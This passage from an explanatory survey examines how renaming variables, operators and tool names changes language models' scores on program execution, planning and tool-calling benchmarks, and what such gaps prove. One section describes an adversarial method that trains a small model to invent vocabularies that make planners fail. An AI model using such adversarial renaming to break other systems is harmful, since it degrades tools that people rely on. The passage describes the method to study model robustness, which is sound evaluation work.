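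In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced identifiers with placeholders and had 17 models answer without step-by-step reasoning. Scores fell by an average of 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench but only 2.4 points on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. Every function in CRUXEval is already called `f`, so renaming has less to remove.

Both explanations predict this. The LiveCodeBench programs are human solutions to LeetCode problems, and their function names are informative but also point to well-known puzzles. A language model wrote the CRUXEval functions for the benchmark. A better experiment would compare newly written programs that have descriptive names with placeholder versions, so that memories of those particular programs could not explain a gap.

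### A gap that was not about names

Models that reason at length lose little accuracy from this kind of change. Lam and colleagues tested three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, on programs with placeholder names, rewritten conditions and added junk code. No score fell by more than 1.75 points, but the models wrote 1.5 to 2.4 times as much reasoning. As in the planning experiments, accuracy alone does not measure the full effect of the change.

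A later result seems to contradict this. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced names in CRUXEval programs with names drawn from popular Python projects. Common names were the most likely to be drawn, so the replacements were familiar, though usually irrelevant to the program. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.2 to 98.4 percent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2 to 75.8 percent. The other 13 models lost an average of 2.8 percentage points.

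GPT-5.2's drop would be an impressive renaming gap if other changes had left its score alone. They didn't:

| What changed | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% |
| Identifiers | 76% |
| Code structure, with the same behaviour | 76% |
| The program's inputs | 80% |
| The wording of the instructions | 76% |

The last row uses the original programs, names and inputs, but with the new instructions, which told the model to analyse types and report errors. Spiess and colleagues found that the model wrongly predicted an error in about 4 percent of the cases it had previously got right. These false errors explain only a small part of the drop.

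GPT-5.2's 99 percent is probably the unusual result. CRUXEval is public, and the model may have scored so high because it had seen these questions in almost exactly this form. If so, it did rely on memory, but the whole prompt triggered the recall, not the variable names. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that the smaller GPT-5 Nano, which lost only 3.3 points from renaming, generalises better because of how OpenAI compressed it. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check either explanation.

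A renaming test should therefore include a third version with the original names and some other harmless change, such as reworded instructions. If that version produces the same drop, the tester has no reason to attribute the drop to the renaming.

### Swapping names that belong to the language

Some names, such as those of Python's built-in functions, fall between identifiers and operators. `len` measures length and `print` displays a value. A program can swap them with the line `len, print = print, len`, after which `len("abc")` displays abc.

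Miceli-Barone and colleagues found in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) that larger models were worse at recognising identifier swaps in Python. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it was an early sign that more training on ordinary code can strengthen a model's habit of giving identifiers their usual meanings.

Counting list items from one, as in ThonPy, changes what a single operation does. Thimmaiah and colleagues went further and changed nearly every operator. The task is the same as in their single-token control, with programs in a small C-like language. The prompt contains the formal rules, the language's grammar and one worked example. An answer counts as correct only if every final value is correct.

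The rules were written in two formats, small-step semantics and K semantics. For the line `b = (a - 2);` when `a` is 7, small-step semantics has one rule for looking up `a`, others for working on each side of the minus sign, another for subtracting once both sides are numbers, and more for the assignment. K semantics covers the same calculation with fewer, broader rules, because the K system evaluates the two sides automatically.

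In the swapped condition, `+` means subtract and `-` means add. It also swaps multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". Keywords such as `while` keep their meanings. The invented condition replaces both operators and keywords with the Caucasian-Albanian letters mentioned earlier.

Here is a three-line program under each set of rules. In place of the rare script, ¤ stands for assignment, § for subtraction and † for addition:

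| Standard | State | Swapped | State | Invented | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 7;` | a = 7 | `a = 7;` | a = 7 | `a ¤ 7;` | a = 7 |
| `b = (a - 2);` | b = 5 | `b = (a - 2);` | b = 9 | `b ¤ (a § 2);` | b = 5 |
| `a = (a + b);` | a = 12 | `a = (a + b);` | a = −2 | `a ¤ (a † b);` | a = 12 |

A model that ignores the swapped rules will answer 12 and 5, which is wrong for both variables.

### Conflict did more harm than unfamiliarity

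The table gives the percentage of correct final states on 162 programs that the researchers adapted by hand. The median program has 19 lines. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and those below the second row are reasoning models.

| Model | No rules, usual symbols | K: usual | K: swapped | K: invented | Small-step: usual | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
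| Qwen2.5 32B, direct answer | 50 | 29 | 4 | 12 | 33 | 4 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | 81 | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Swapping was worse than inventing in 29 of the 30 comparisons in the full study. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro with K semantics.

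The simple model of habit in an earlier section also predicted a larger drop from a reversed rule, but only because a guess between True and False is right half the time. The final values of several variables are almost impossible to guess, so a model that relied entirely on habit should have failed about equally often with invented and swapped symbols. Instead, with K semantics and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5 32B got 56 percent right with invented symbols and 8 percent with swapped ones. It could often apply an unfamiliar rule as long as the symbol had no familiar meaning that conflicted with the rule.

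Trouble reading the formal notation is an unlikely cause. In a separate multiple-choice test, models matched rules with plain-English descriptions, choosing from five options. Most scored near the maximum, whether the symbols were usual, swapped or invented.

Scores depended on the format of the rules. QwQ 32B scored 71 percent with swapped operators under K semantics and 7 percent under small-step semantics, while o3-mini did better with small-step. Testing with only one format could have led to quite different conclusions about QwQ, depending on which format was used.

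Including the K rules in the prompt also changed scores on the ordinary language. Most reasoning models improved, but Qwen2.5 32B, answering directly, fell from 50 to 29 percent. It scored 12 percent with the invented symbols, so the fair gap is 17 points, measured against the prompt with rules, rather than 38 points, measured against the prompt without them.

These programs used random strings as variable names in every condition, so the study can't measure an identifier gap. But GPT-5-mini's perfect score without rules shows that it could follow short programs with meaningless variable names.

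#### Longer programs

Longer programs brought much larger losses. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used a program generator to make 165 programs with a median of 794 lines and deeply nested conditions. The scores with K semantics were:

| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 14% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 26% | 49% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 3 and 6 points on the short programs, so its small gap on the easy test was a poor guide to its gap on the harder one. Prompt length is more difficult to rule out as a cause there, because the single-token control used only short programs.

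A correct final state also doesn't guarantee that the steps were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted 99 percent of the short programs' final states, but when Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for a complete record of every rule and intermediate state under small-step semantics, it got only 32 percent of the programs entirely right. Part of this difference comes from strict scoring, since a long record has many more places for a mistake.

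### Why a follow-up reversed the order

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same language for a task with a much shorter answer. The model only has to decide whether a program is valid and, if it isn't, which rule it breaks. The researchers made five faulty versions of each of 491 valid programs, one for each type of error. They chose invented symbols that are one token each.

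On the programs adapted by hand, the median drop was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with invented symbols, the reverse of the earlier order. These were fairly small open models, but their size alone doesn't explain the reversal.

A better explanation is that the swap doesn't change most of the answers. Two of the errors are `break` and `continue` outside a loop, and the swap doesn't change keywords. Using an undeclared variable and taking a remainder with a zero divisor don't depend on swapped operators either. Of the errors, only ordinary division by zero is affected, because multiplication and division have changed places. These cases make up one sixth of the test, so a model that failed all of them and no others would lose 16.7 points. The strongest models lost around 20. By contrast, the invented symbols replaced the keywords too, and Marinov and colleagues found that errors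 involving `break` and `continue` then became much harder to identify.

Some of the strongest models did worse with swapped operators than with invented symbols. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B dropped from 99 to 77 percent with swapped operators under K semantics, but only to 98 percent with invented symbols. So a tester can't compare the two kinds of change without first counting how many answers depend on the altered symbols.

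### Current models

The most recent scores come from *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026). The researchers mainly studied whether models can prove that two programs do the same thing, but they first tested whether the models could run the programs. They designed one language with invented operators, such as □ for addition, and another that also inverts conditions, so that a conditional runs its second branch when the condition is true and a loop repeats while its condition is false.

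Each of the 100 questions per language contains two programs, with a median of 42 statements between them. The model has to predict both outputs correctly:

| Model | Invented operators | Invented operators and inverted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 73% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 55% |

These questions have no version with ordinary operators, so nobody can calculate the gap directly. But no baseline can exceed 100 percent, which limits how much the invented operators can have lowered each model's score. They can't have lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score at all, and they can have lowered Claude Opus 5.5's by at most four points. For GLM-5.3 the limit is 28 points, which is too loose to be very informative.

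Every model did worse with inverted conditions, although the top three got only one to five more questions wrong. The steps the models reported changed more than their outputs. The researchers compared how often each rule appeared in a model's record with how often it should have appeared. On a scale where 100 means the counts match exactly, Qwen3.8-27B fell from 98 to 70, even though it still predicted both outputs correctly for 91 percent of the pairs. It may have converted the inverted loops into ordinary ones and reported the rules for those. That would be a sensible way to get the right answer, much like converting base 7 to base 10, but it would mean the model used a rule it already knew.

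## Renaming in tool calls

A tool is a function that a language model can ask other software to run, for instance to send an email or look up an exchange rate. Developers call a model that uses tools in this way an agent. Unlike a model that predicts a program's output, which can read every action in advance, an agent has to choose each action itself, and it often can't tell what the next one requires until it sees the result of the last.

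*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool as $t = (n, d, p, e)$, where $n$ is its name, $d$ its description, $p$ its parameters and $e$ the code it runs. The prompt contains the user's request and the name, description and parameters of every available tool. To call a tool, the model writes its name and a value for each parameter. The software runs $e$ with those values and adds the result to the model's context. The model then makes another call or answers the user.

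State tracking matters in tool calls because one call can change what later calls do. If a model switches a project to Java 17 and then builds it, the result of the build depends on the switch. Other calls change nothing but return a value that a later call needs.

### Masking one part at a time

The tool in this example comes from an agent that repairs Android apps. Its one parameter is a whole number. The masked versions are illustrations, with K1 in place of the telling words:

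| Part | Full wording | Name masked | Parameter label masked | Descriptions masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | change_java_version | tool_A | change_java_version | change_java_version |
| Description | Changes the active Java version | Changes the active Java version | Changes the active Java version | Changes the active K1 |
| Parameter label | version | version | arg_1 | version |
| Parameter description | The target Java version | The target Java version | The target Java version | The target K1 |

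The model can still learn what the tool does from its description when the name is masked, and what to put in the parameter from the parameter's own description when the label is masked. When the descriptions are masked, the model has to rely on the name and the label, which are very informative for this tool.

Masking all the wording would still leave some clues. The real definition lists the allowed values as 11, 17 and 20 to 23, which a model trained on text about Java may recognise as version numbers. The model can also call the tool and get further clues from the result.

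Hallinan and colleagues separate these sources in a benchmark of simple function calls. They give every function an anonymous name that changes with each problem, and they remove its documentation. There are two easier versions, one that restores the description and one that restores the parameter names.

### Repairing Android apps

Son, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Android Build Repair*, tested masking on 184 build failures from 26 Android projects. Their agent, GradleFixer, can read and edit files and has three special tools for building the app, running other commands in the build software and changing the Java version. The comparison agent instead has a shell, a command line where it can run anything. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with at most 30 model calls per failure.

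| Agent | Build failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Shell | 54.3% |
| Shell, with instructions for the relevant commands | 58.9% |
| Special tools, full wording | 74.0% |
| Special tools, names masked | 73.5% |
| Special tools, descriptions masked | 63.4% |
| Special tools, names and descriptions masked | 64.9% |

Masking the names lowered the score by half a point, or about one build failure, while masking keywords in the descriptions lowered it by 10.6 points. If the conditions were separate samples of 184, the 10.6-point drop would be 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably real. The 95 percent interval for the effect of masking names would run from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 8, so masking names could have a moderate effect in either direction.

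It makes sense that names mattered so little, because the tool descriptions are glosses in the sense used for the two-box world. When the description says that a tool changes the Java version, the name change_java_version adds no information. The model only needs some string to call the tool, and tool_A is enough.

The set-up also made it easy to recover from a wrong guess. The special tools return the same raw output as the shell commands they replace, so a model that calls a masked tool and gets back a build log can probably infer which command it ran. A wrong first guess uses one of 30 turns.

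GradleFixer did 10.6 points better than the plain shell agent even with its tool names and descriptions masked. Son and colleagues attribute this to the simpler format and the smaller set of actions. The lead over the shell agent with instructions was only 6 points, or 1.2 standard errors, so it's less clear that the masked tools helped more than the instructions did.

Names mattered more in Elder, Murthi and colleagues' *Live API-Bench* (2025), which turns database questions into tool calls. Replacing function names with "func" and a number made models slightly worse on questions that need a single call, but they failed badly on those that need several. In multi-step questions, each call gets a label so that later calls can refer to its output. A model that writes the whole sequence before anything runs can't use the results to discover that it has misread func3. That may explain part of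 the difference from GradleFixer, which received each result before its next step.

### A new name for the right tool only

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that names had a much larger effect, even though the descriptions remained. They took about 1,000 requests from two public benchmarks and changed only the definition of the correct tool, leaving the other tools in the list (at most nine) with their usual wording.

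One request is for the euro-dollar exchange rate on a past date. In the standard version, C1, the correct tool is currency_conversion.get_rate. C2 renames it fx_historical_lookup and keeps the description. C3 keeps the name and rewrites the description. C4 renames the arguments, so that from_currency becomes source_unit and date becomes temporal_ref. C5 makes all three changes and shuffles the argument order.

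The table separates two kinds of error. The first is choosing a wrong or nonexistent tool. The second is choosing the right tool but giving it a made-up argument name, a wrong value or an incomplete set of arguments.

| Version | Wrong tool, Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong tool, Qwen 3.5 9B | Bad arguments, Llama | Bad arguments, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: standard | 22.7% | 19.4% | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| C2: new tool name | 50.4% | 47.5% | 14.1% | 13.2% |
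| C3: new description | 31.5% | 29.3% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| C4: new argument names | 26.4% | 20.9% | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| C5: all three | 46.6% | 41.9% | 24.3% | 25.7% |

(For C4 and C5, the main results combine both kinds of error in one rate, and the wrong-tool figures here follow from it. Comparing that combined rate of 46.1 percent for Llama in C4 with the 22.7 percent in C1 would exaggerate the effect. Counted the same way, C1 comes to 32.3 percent.)

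Renaming mainly affected the part of the call that was renamed. A new tool name added about 28 points to the wrong-tool rate and less than 2 to the rate of bad arguments. New argument names more than doubled the rate of bad arguments but had little effect on the choice of tool. In SitTest, by contrast, invented functors lowered scores while invented argument labels often raised them. But a SitTest label such as BOX-2 only identifies an object, whereas a tool's argument name, such as from_currency, describes a value's role, so in that respect it is closer to a functor.

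The models chose the right tool somewhat more often in C5 than in C2, although C5 changes more. Perhaps the new descriptions fit the new names better. In the currency example, the rewritten description mentions "foreign exchange", which helps explain "fx".

#### Competition from familiar names

In the tests by Qi and colleagues, unlike in the Android study, the model must choose between the renamed tool and others, such as currency_conversion.convert, whose names still match the request. GradleFixer's special tools do different jobs and are hard to confuse once the model has read their descriptions. Qi and colleagues also score only one call, so the model can't recover from a wrong choice.

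To find the habit behind these errors, the researchers removed the tool list and asked each of six models for a call ten times. On average, a model's most common choice made up 61 to 78 percent of its answers, depending on the model. The researchers then replaced the preferred tool with an equivalent one that had a different name and a reworded description. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly 18 percent of the time on the fifth of requests where its preference was weakest, and 79 percent of the time on the fifth where it was strongest. When the list contained its preferred tool, it chose wrongly 5 to 6 percent of the time, regardless of how strong the preference was.

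This is better evidence of a natural-language prior than a gap alone, because the researchers measured the habit separately and it predicted where the errors occurred. The difficulty of the requests can't easily explain the pattern, since the same requests caused few errors when the preferred tool was available.

Such a habit can be strong in practice. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the prompt didn't define one. The model used that name whenever it edited a file. Adding a tool with that name solved the problem.

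Stronger models make fewer of these errors but still depend on names. GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong-tool rate rose from 3.9 percent in C1 to 19.6 percent in C2, and Kimi K3's rose from 4.9 to 26.7 percent. Both models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning greatly reduced how much renaming hurt performance in planning problems, and it may well do the same here, but Qi and colleagues didn't test that with these models.

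The descriptions did contain enough information. Qi and colleagues built a method that detects a likely conflict from the model's internal activity and then increases the model's attention to the tool definitions. This method reduced Llama's wrong-tool rate in C2 from 50.4 to 8.6 percent without changing the prompt or the weights.

### New names with the old meaning

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EO-Gym*, found that renaming tools had almost no effect. They trained a small model to use 35 tools to answer questions about satellite images, then renamed all the tools it could see. The model solved 65 percent of the tasks on the first attempt with the old names and 66 percent with the new ones.

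Ma and colleagues changed only the first word of each tool name, replacing it with a synonym, so compute_vegetation_mask became derive_vegetation_mask. The result is good evidence that the model hadn't simply memorised exact strings, which is what they wanted to check. It can't show whether the model relied on the meaning of "vegetation mask", because the new name still contains those words.

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of replacement for household tasks, where Take becomes Pickup and the parameter "object" becomes "item". *AgentLTL* (2026) changes names more drastically, giving arithmetic functions names from fields such as medicine and finance, for instance enumerate_patients. It also checks whether the model makes its calls in the required order, and it rewrites the ordering rules to use the new names.

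### Losing track of values between calls

FuncBenchGen, a test generator by Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, replaces almost all the meaningful wording. It first draws a graph in which each function is a point and an arrow means that one function needs another's output. The model never sees the graph. It sees a list of functions, some starting values and the name of a variable to find. This is a small example, condensed from theirs:

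```
Known:     mfmjsy = 731
func_yep:  takes mfmjsy (type_uxe, subtype_muw)
           produces a value of type_beo, subtype_dej
func_ayj:  takes riivq (type_beo, subtype_dej)
           produces sjyav (type_wdc, subtype_uqq)
Find:      sjyav
```

The model has to call func_yep with 731, detect that the result has the type and subtype func_ayj needs, and pass it to func_ayj. In an earlier version, the output of one function had the same variable name as the input of the next. Maekawa and colleagues found this made the problem too easy, presumably because a model could just match labels, as it can in SitTest.

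A function that receives a wrong input returns a random wrong number, with no error message, so one mistake can spoil all the later calls that depend on it. The generator can also add functions that the model doesn't need. These hurt performance the most when they accepted values from the necessary functions.

The table shows how often three models from 2025 found the right value:

| Calls required | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
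|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.5% | 46.5% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |

Small errors add up quickly over a chain of calls, which can make the decline look steep. If every required call had the same independent chance of being right, GPT-5's scores would correspond to about 94, 91 and 91 percent per call. So its accuracy per call may hardly have changed between ten calls and twenty.

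None of GPT-5's 6,054 faulty calls in these tests named a nonexistent function, so the errors evidently didn't come from miscopying strings such as func_yep. GPT-5 also had no better-known tool to call by mistake, unlike the models that had to choose fx_historical_lookup from a list of familiar names.

In 79.6 percent of the faulty calls, GPT-5 tried to use a variable before any call had established its value. In the other 20.4 percent, the value had been established but the model supplied a different one. Maekawa and colleagues count the first kind as errors in the order of calls and only the second as state-tracking errors. The two kinds are hard to separate, since a model that has lost track of which values it has found will also call functions too early.

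When each function also returned a list of all the values found so far, including any wrong ones, GPT-5's success rate on five-call problems with connected distractors rose from 62.5 to 81.3 percent. The list gave the model no new information, so the gain suggests that keeping track of the values was a large part of the difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or got slightly worse.

FuncBenchGen has no familiar-word condition, so we can't tell from its scores how much the invented names affected performance. A matching version could use the same graphs with names such as find_hotel and book_taxi. Both versions would need the same type labels, because otherwise the familiar names would also reveal which functions belong together.

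### Training with masked names

In *Hammer* (2024), Lin, Wen and colleagues tried to train models not to depend on names. They had noticed that xLAM-1B-fc, a small function-calling model, did much worse when random strings replaced the function and parameter names, even though the descriptions were complete.

Their method, function masking, makes the same replacement in the training examples. It swaps function and parameter names for random strings and changes the correct answer to match, so the model can't succeed by memorising which name goes with which request. It also randomises default values and moves them into the descriptions. Huang and colleagues' Blocksworld planner was trained without such variation.

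The resulting Hammer model lost much less performance than xLAM when the names became random. The two models also differed in their starting model and some of their training data, so masking may not explain the whole difference. Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of masking better by training one small model with different shares of masked examples. More masking slowed the model's progress on the benchmark it was training on but improved its results on another.

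More recent results from Qi and colleagues are similar. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with Gorilla, an older method that uses fixed names. This training lowered the model's wrong-tool rate from 22.7 to 13.2 percent with the standard names but raised it from 50.4 to 58.9 percent when the correct tool was renamed. RoTTuning, which varies the names during training, lowered the rate for renamed tools to 35.3 percent. When only the description changed, however, RoTTuning raised the rate from 31.5 to 35.2 percent.

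## What a gap, or no gap, proves

When GPT-4's Blocksworld score collapsed under new names, *PlanBench* (2022) concluded that the model's earlier success was "more likely due to pattern matching rather than reasoning". The argument is that reasoning would have survived the change. People also argue the converse, that a model must have been reasoning if its score survives. Both arguments depend on assumptions that don't hold in general. The first is that new names take away nothing except a shortcut, and the second is that no shortcut can survive new names.

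### Other reasons for a gap

*PlanBench*'s inference is an example of what *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model that fails a task always lacks the ability the task is meant to measure. The model may instead have failed at something else the task requires. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 matched people on altered alphabets once it could use code to find the letters' positions, so its earlier trouble may have been a case of this. A renamed test has at least three such extra requirements.

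#### Looking up the gloss

Whenever a prompt mentions ZEM, the model has to connect it with a definition that may be thousands of tokens back. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of values right when it remembers the definition correctly, but in one prompt out of ten it confuses ZEM with the functor for locked boxes and gets only 50 percent right. Its score in the renamed condition is then $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 50 = 90.5$ percent. The 4.5-point gap comes from confusing the definitions, not from any difficulty in following what happens to the boxes.

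In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities, including solving analogies and judging grammar. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. This makes it risky to compare gaps across models. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, renaming lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 41 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6 percent. Gemini may depend less on familiar words, or it may be better at handling a long list of definitions.

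One control is to repeat the glosses directly before the question in both versions. If the gap shrinks, difficulty looking up the glosses caused part of it. Another control is a comprehension check placed as far after the gloss as the real question is. This check requires the model to use the definition but not to track state.

#### Losing useful information

Good names also help a model that reads the prompt properly, just as they help people read code. The word "unstack" correctly suggests that the block ends up in the hand. This help is a natural-language prior, so a gap can show that the model used what it had learned about the words. But the model may have used that knowledge to help it follow the changes in the prompt, rather than to avoid following them.

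Part of the remedy is to spell out in both versions whatever the familiar names imply, such as which actions affect which property. A counterfactual condition, in which the prompt gives familiar words different meanings, is more informative. A model that uses a word only as a hint should then stop relying on it, while a model that answers from habit will keep giving the answer that fits the usual meaning. In the program-execution tests by Thimmaiah and colleagues, nearly every model did worse with swapped operators than with invented symbols. Missing hints can't explain that, because all the symbols in the swapped version were familiar. The usual meanings probably overrode the rules in the prompt.

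#### An unusual-looking prompt

A model trained on ordinary text might do worse on any prompt full of strange strings, even if the strings are irrelevant to the problem. Researchers can test this by adding the strings to a prompt that the model can answer without using them.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used this kind of control in an experiment on invented languages. They asked models for a short story under three conditions. One prompt simply asked for a story in English. Another also contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw", but still asked for ordinary English. The last presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In the median GPT-4o story, rare pairs made up 0, 0.2 and 56.6 percent of all letter pairs, respectively. Seeing the strings had very little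 effect on GPT-4o's writing compared with being told to use them. (The control matters, because Llama, a base model without instruction training, didn't reliably use more rare pairs when told to than when it had merely seen them.)

For a state-tracking test, the familiar prompt could include the whole list of invented tokens and their meanings, with an instruction to ignore it and answer in ordinary words. If the score then falls as far as it does in the renamed condition, the tester can't attribute the drop to the loss of the familiar names.

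Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, also examined this explanation. They trained a small language model to invent names that make planning fail, rewarding it when another model produced a wrong plan and when the names were far in meaning from the originals. A symbolic solver checked that every renamed problem still had a solution. They compared these names with random English words and with names the small model produced before training. The tasks were Blocksworld and two simple grid worlds, one about walking to an object and one about fetching a key to unlock a door.

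| Task | Model | Original names | Random words | Names before training | Names after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |

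Obadinma and Zhu report that neither prompt length nor perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a language model) was the main reason for the failures. This is evidence against the unusual-prompt explanation for these vocabularies, though they may look less strange than NvSWxzvJb.

The table also shows how much a gap depends on the choice of names. On the door task, DeepSeek-R1's gap is 10 points with random words and 69 points with the trained names. The trained names came from a search for the worst case, so 69 points is a poor estimate of how much ordinary renaming would lower the score. But 10 points isn't the model's "true" gap either, so a tester who reports a gap has to report the vocabulary with it.

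### Translating back

A model can also do equally well in both conditions without tracking anything. In the two-box world, the gloss says that ZEM(MIP-1)=True means the box MIP-1 is open. The model can use this gloss to turn ZEM back into OPENED and MIP-1 back into BOX-1. It can then solve the familiar problem however it usually does and put the invented names back into its answer.

Let $f$ be the model's way of solving the familiar problem, $r$ the renaming and $r^{-1}$ the translation back. On a renamed prompt $y$, the model then computes

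$$g(y) = r\big(f(r^{-1}(y))\big).$$

If $y$ is the renamed version of a familiar prompt $x$, then $r^{-1}(y) = x$, and so

$$g(r(x)) = r(f(x)).$$

A correct solver satisfies this condition, but the derivation doesn't require $f$ to be correct. If $f$ relies entirely on what usually follows words such as "open" and "close", perfect translation applies the same associations to the invented names, so the mistakes are the same and the gap is exactly zero.

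Wu and colleagues concede that when a test only replaces words, a model may be able to change them back and recall a memorised answer. For example, a model that has memorised a logic puzzle with nine premises about dogs could solve the same puzzle about "headphones" by changing the word back to "dogs". They couldn't find a good way to prevent this in their logic task, and they suggest that it may explain why models did fairly well there. In their drawing task, which asked for rotated or flipped pictures, they banned the commands that would have let a model draw the usual picture and then rotate or flip it.

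Changing a rule makes translation harder. A model might try to convert ThonPy into Python by subtracting one from every number in square brackets. That works for lists but fails for dictionaries, where the value in brackets is a key, not a position.

#### Is translation a failure?

We would normally say that a musician who transposes a familiar tune knows it. Wu and colleagues suggest, however, that a model's reliance on transposing could be a sign that it has learned the melody too narrowly, in one key.

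For state tracking, the ability to look up an unfamiliar word's meaning is often exactly what the tester needs. Training can't have taught the model that ZEM means "open", so the model has to get this from the prompt and apply it consistently. A company whose software has strange field names, for example, would be happy with a model that translates them correctly.

Translation does become a failure when the familiar word is only roughly equivalent to the gloss. Suppose that the prompt defines ZEM(MIP-1)=True as "MIP-1 has been open at some point since MIP-2 last closed", and that MIP-2 is open at the start:

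| Steps | Right answer for ZEM(MIP-1) | "Is open now" | "Has ever been opened" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close MIP-2, open MIP-1, close MIP-1 | True | False | True |
| Open MIP-1, close MIP-1, close MIP-2 | False | False | True |

A model that replaces ZEM with either common meaning of "opened" gets one of the two questions wrong. If it replaces ZEM with the whole definition, it is applying the definition. Definitions without a one-word equivalent can therefore detect careless translation, which ordinary renaming can't.

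#### Being able to translate and doing it

Older models made surprisingly little use of translation, even with help. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) prints a prompt that raised GPT-4's score on Mystery Blocksworld only to 10 percent. The prompt included the meanings of terms such as "Harmony" (an empty hand), a suggestion to think in terms of blocks, and a reminder to translate the plan back. If GPT-4 had translated reliably, it should have come close to its score of roughly 34 percent in plain Blocksworld.

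Obadinma and Zhu tested the two stages separately. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the renamed task descriptions and asked it to use the rules to guess an everyday meaning for each name. Another model judged whether the guesses captured the original functions. In the task about walking to an object, DeepSeek-R1 recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies in which its planning had failed. When the researchers rewrote the problems with its guesses, it planned well again. Its guesses were somewhat less accurate in Blocksworld.

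So DeepSeek-R1 could work out what the names meant and plan with familiar names, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that combining the two is the difficulty. Their experiment fits that explanation, but it also gave the model a second attempt with a clean prompt and an explicit instruction to look for everyday meanings. Without that instruction, the model may not have translated the names at all.

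### What written reasoning can reveal

Reasoning models can write out a small dictionary of the invented tokens in their reasoning, solve the problem in familiar words and convert the answer at the end. When the reasoning is visible, a tester can see this translation, as Corrêa and colleagues did when Gemini 3.1 Pro identified a renamed puzzle as Sokoban.

A tester could go further and count how many answers include a translation, then compare their accuracy with that of the others. Models may translate more often when a problem is hard, so this comparison can't show whether translation helped. A better experiment would assign prompts at random to encourage translation, discourage it or leave it open. Where it matters that the model can't translate, the prompt can describe only the effects of each action and leave out the familiar words altogether. (The model may still recognise the problem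 from its structure, as Gemini did.)

A model's written reasoning can also suggest a cause of failure that accuracy alone doesn't show. In the task about walking to an object, Obadinma and Zhu counted expressions such as "wait", which often mark a correction. DeepSeek-R1 used about 34 per answer with the trained attacker's less harmful vocabularies but only about 4 with the most harmful ones. It may have stopped checking its work, perhaps because it didn't detect that anything was wrong. In Blocksworld the drop was proportionally much smaller, from 68 to 43.

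A model's reply is not always a good guide to how it got its answer. Valmeekam and colleagues print two of o1-preview's replies to renamed problems. In the reply with misleading words, the model lists the preconditions and effects of every action in terms of Pain, Province and Harmony, without mentioning blocks. It seems to reason from the new rules alone, but it may have thought about blocks in its longer reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden. In the reply with random strings, the model correctly begins by unstacking one object from another, but wrongly explains that this "reverses the relationship" between them. According to the rules in the prompt, the action only ends that relationship.

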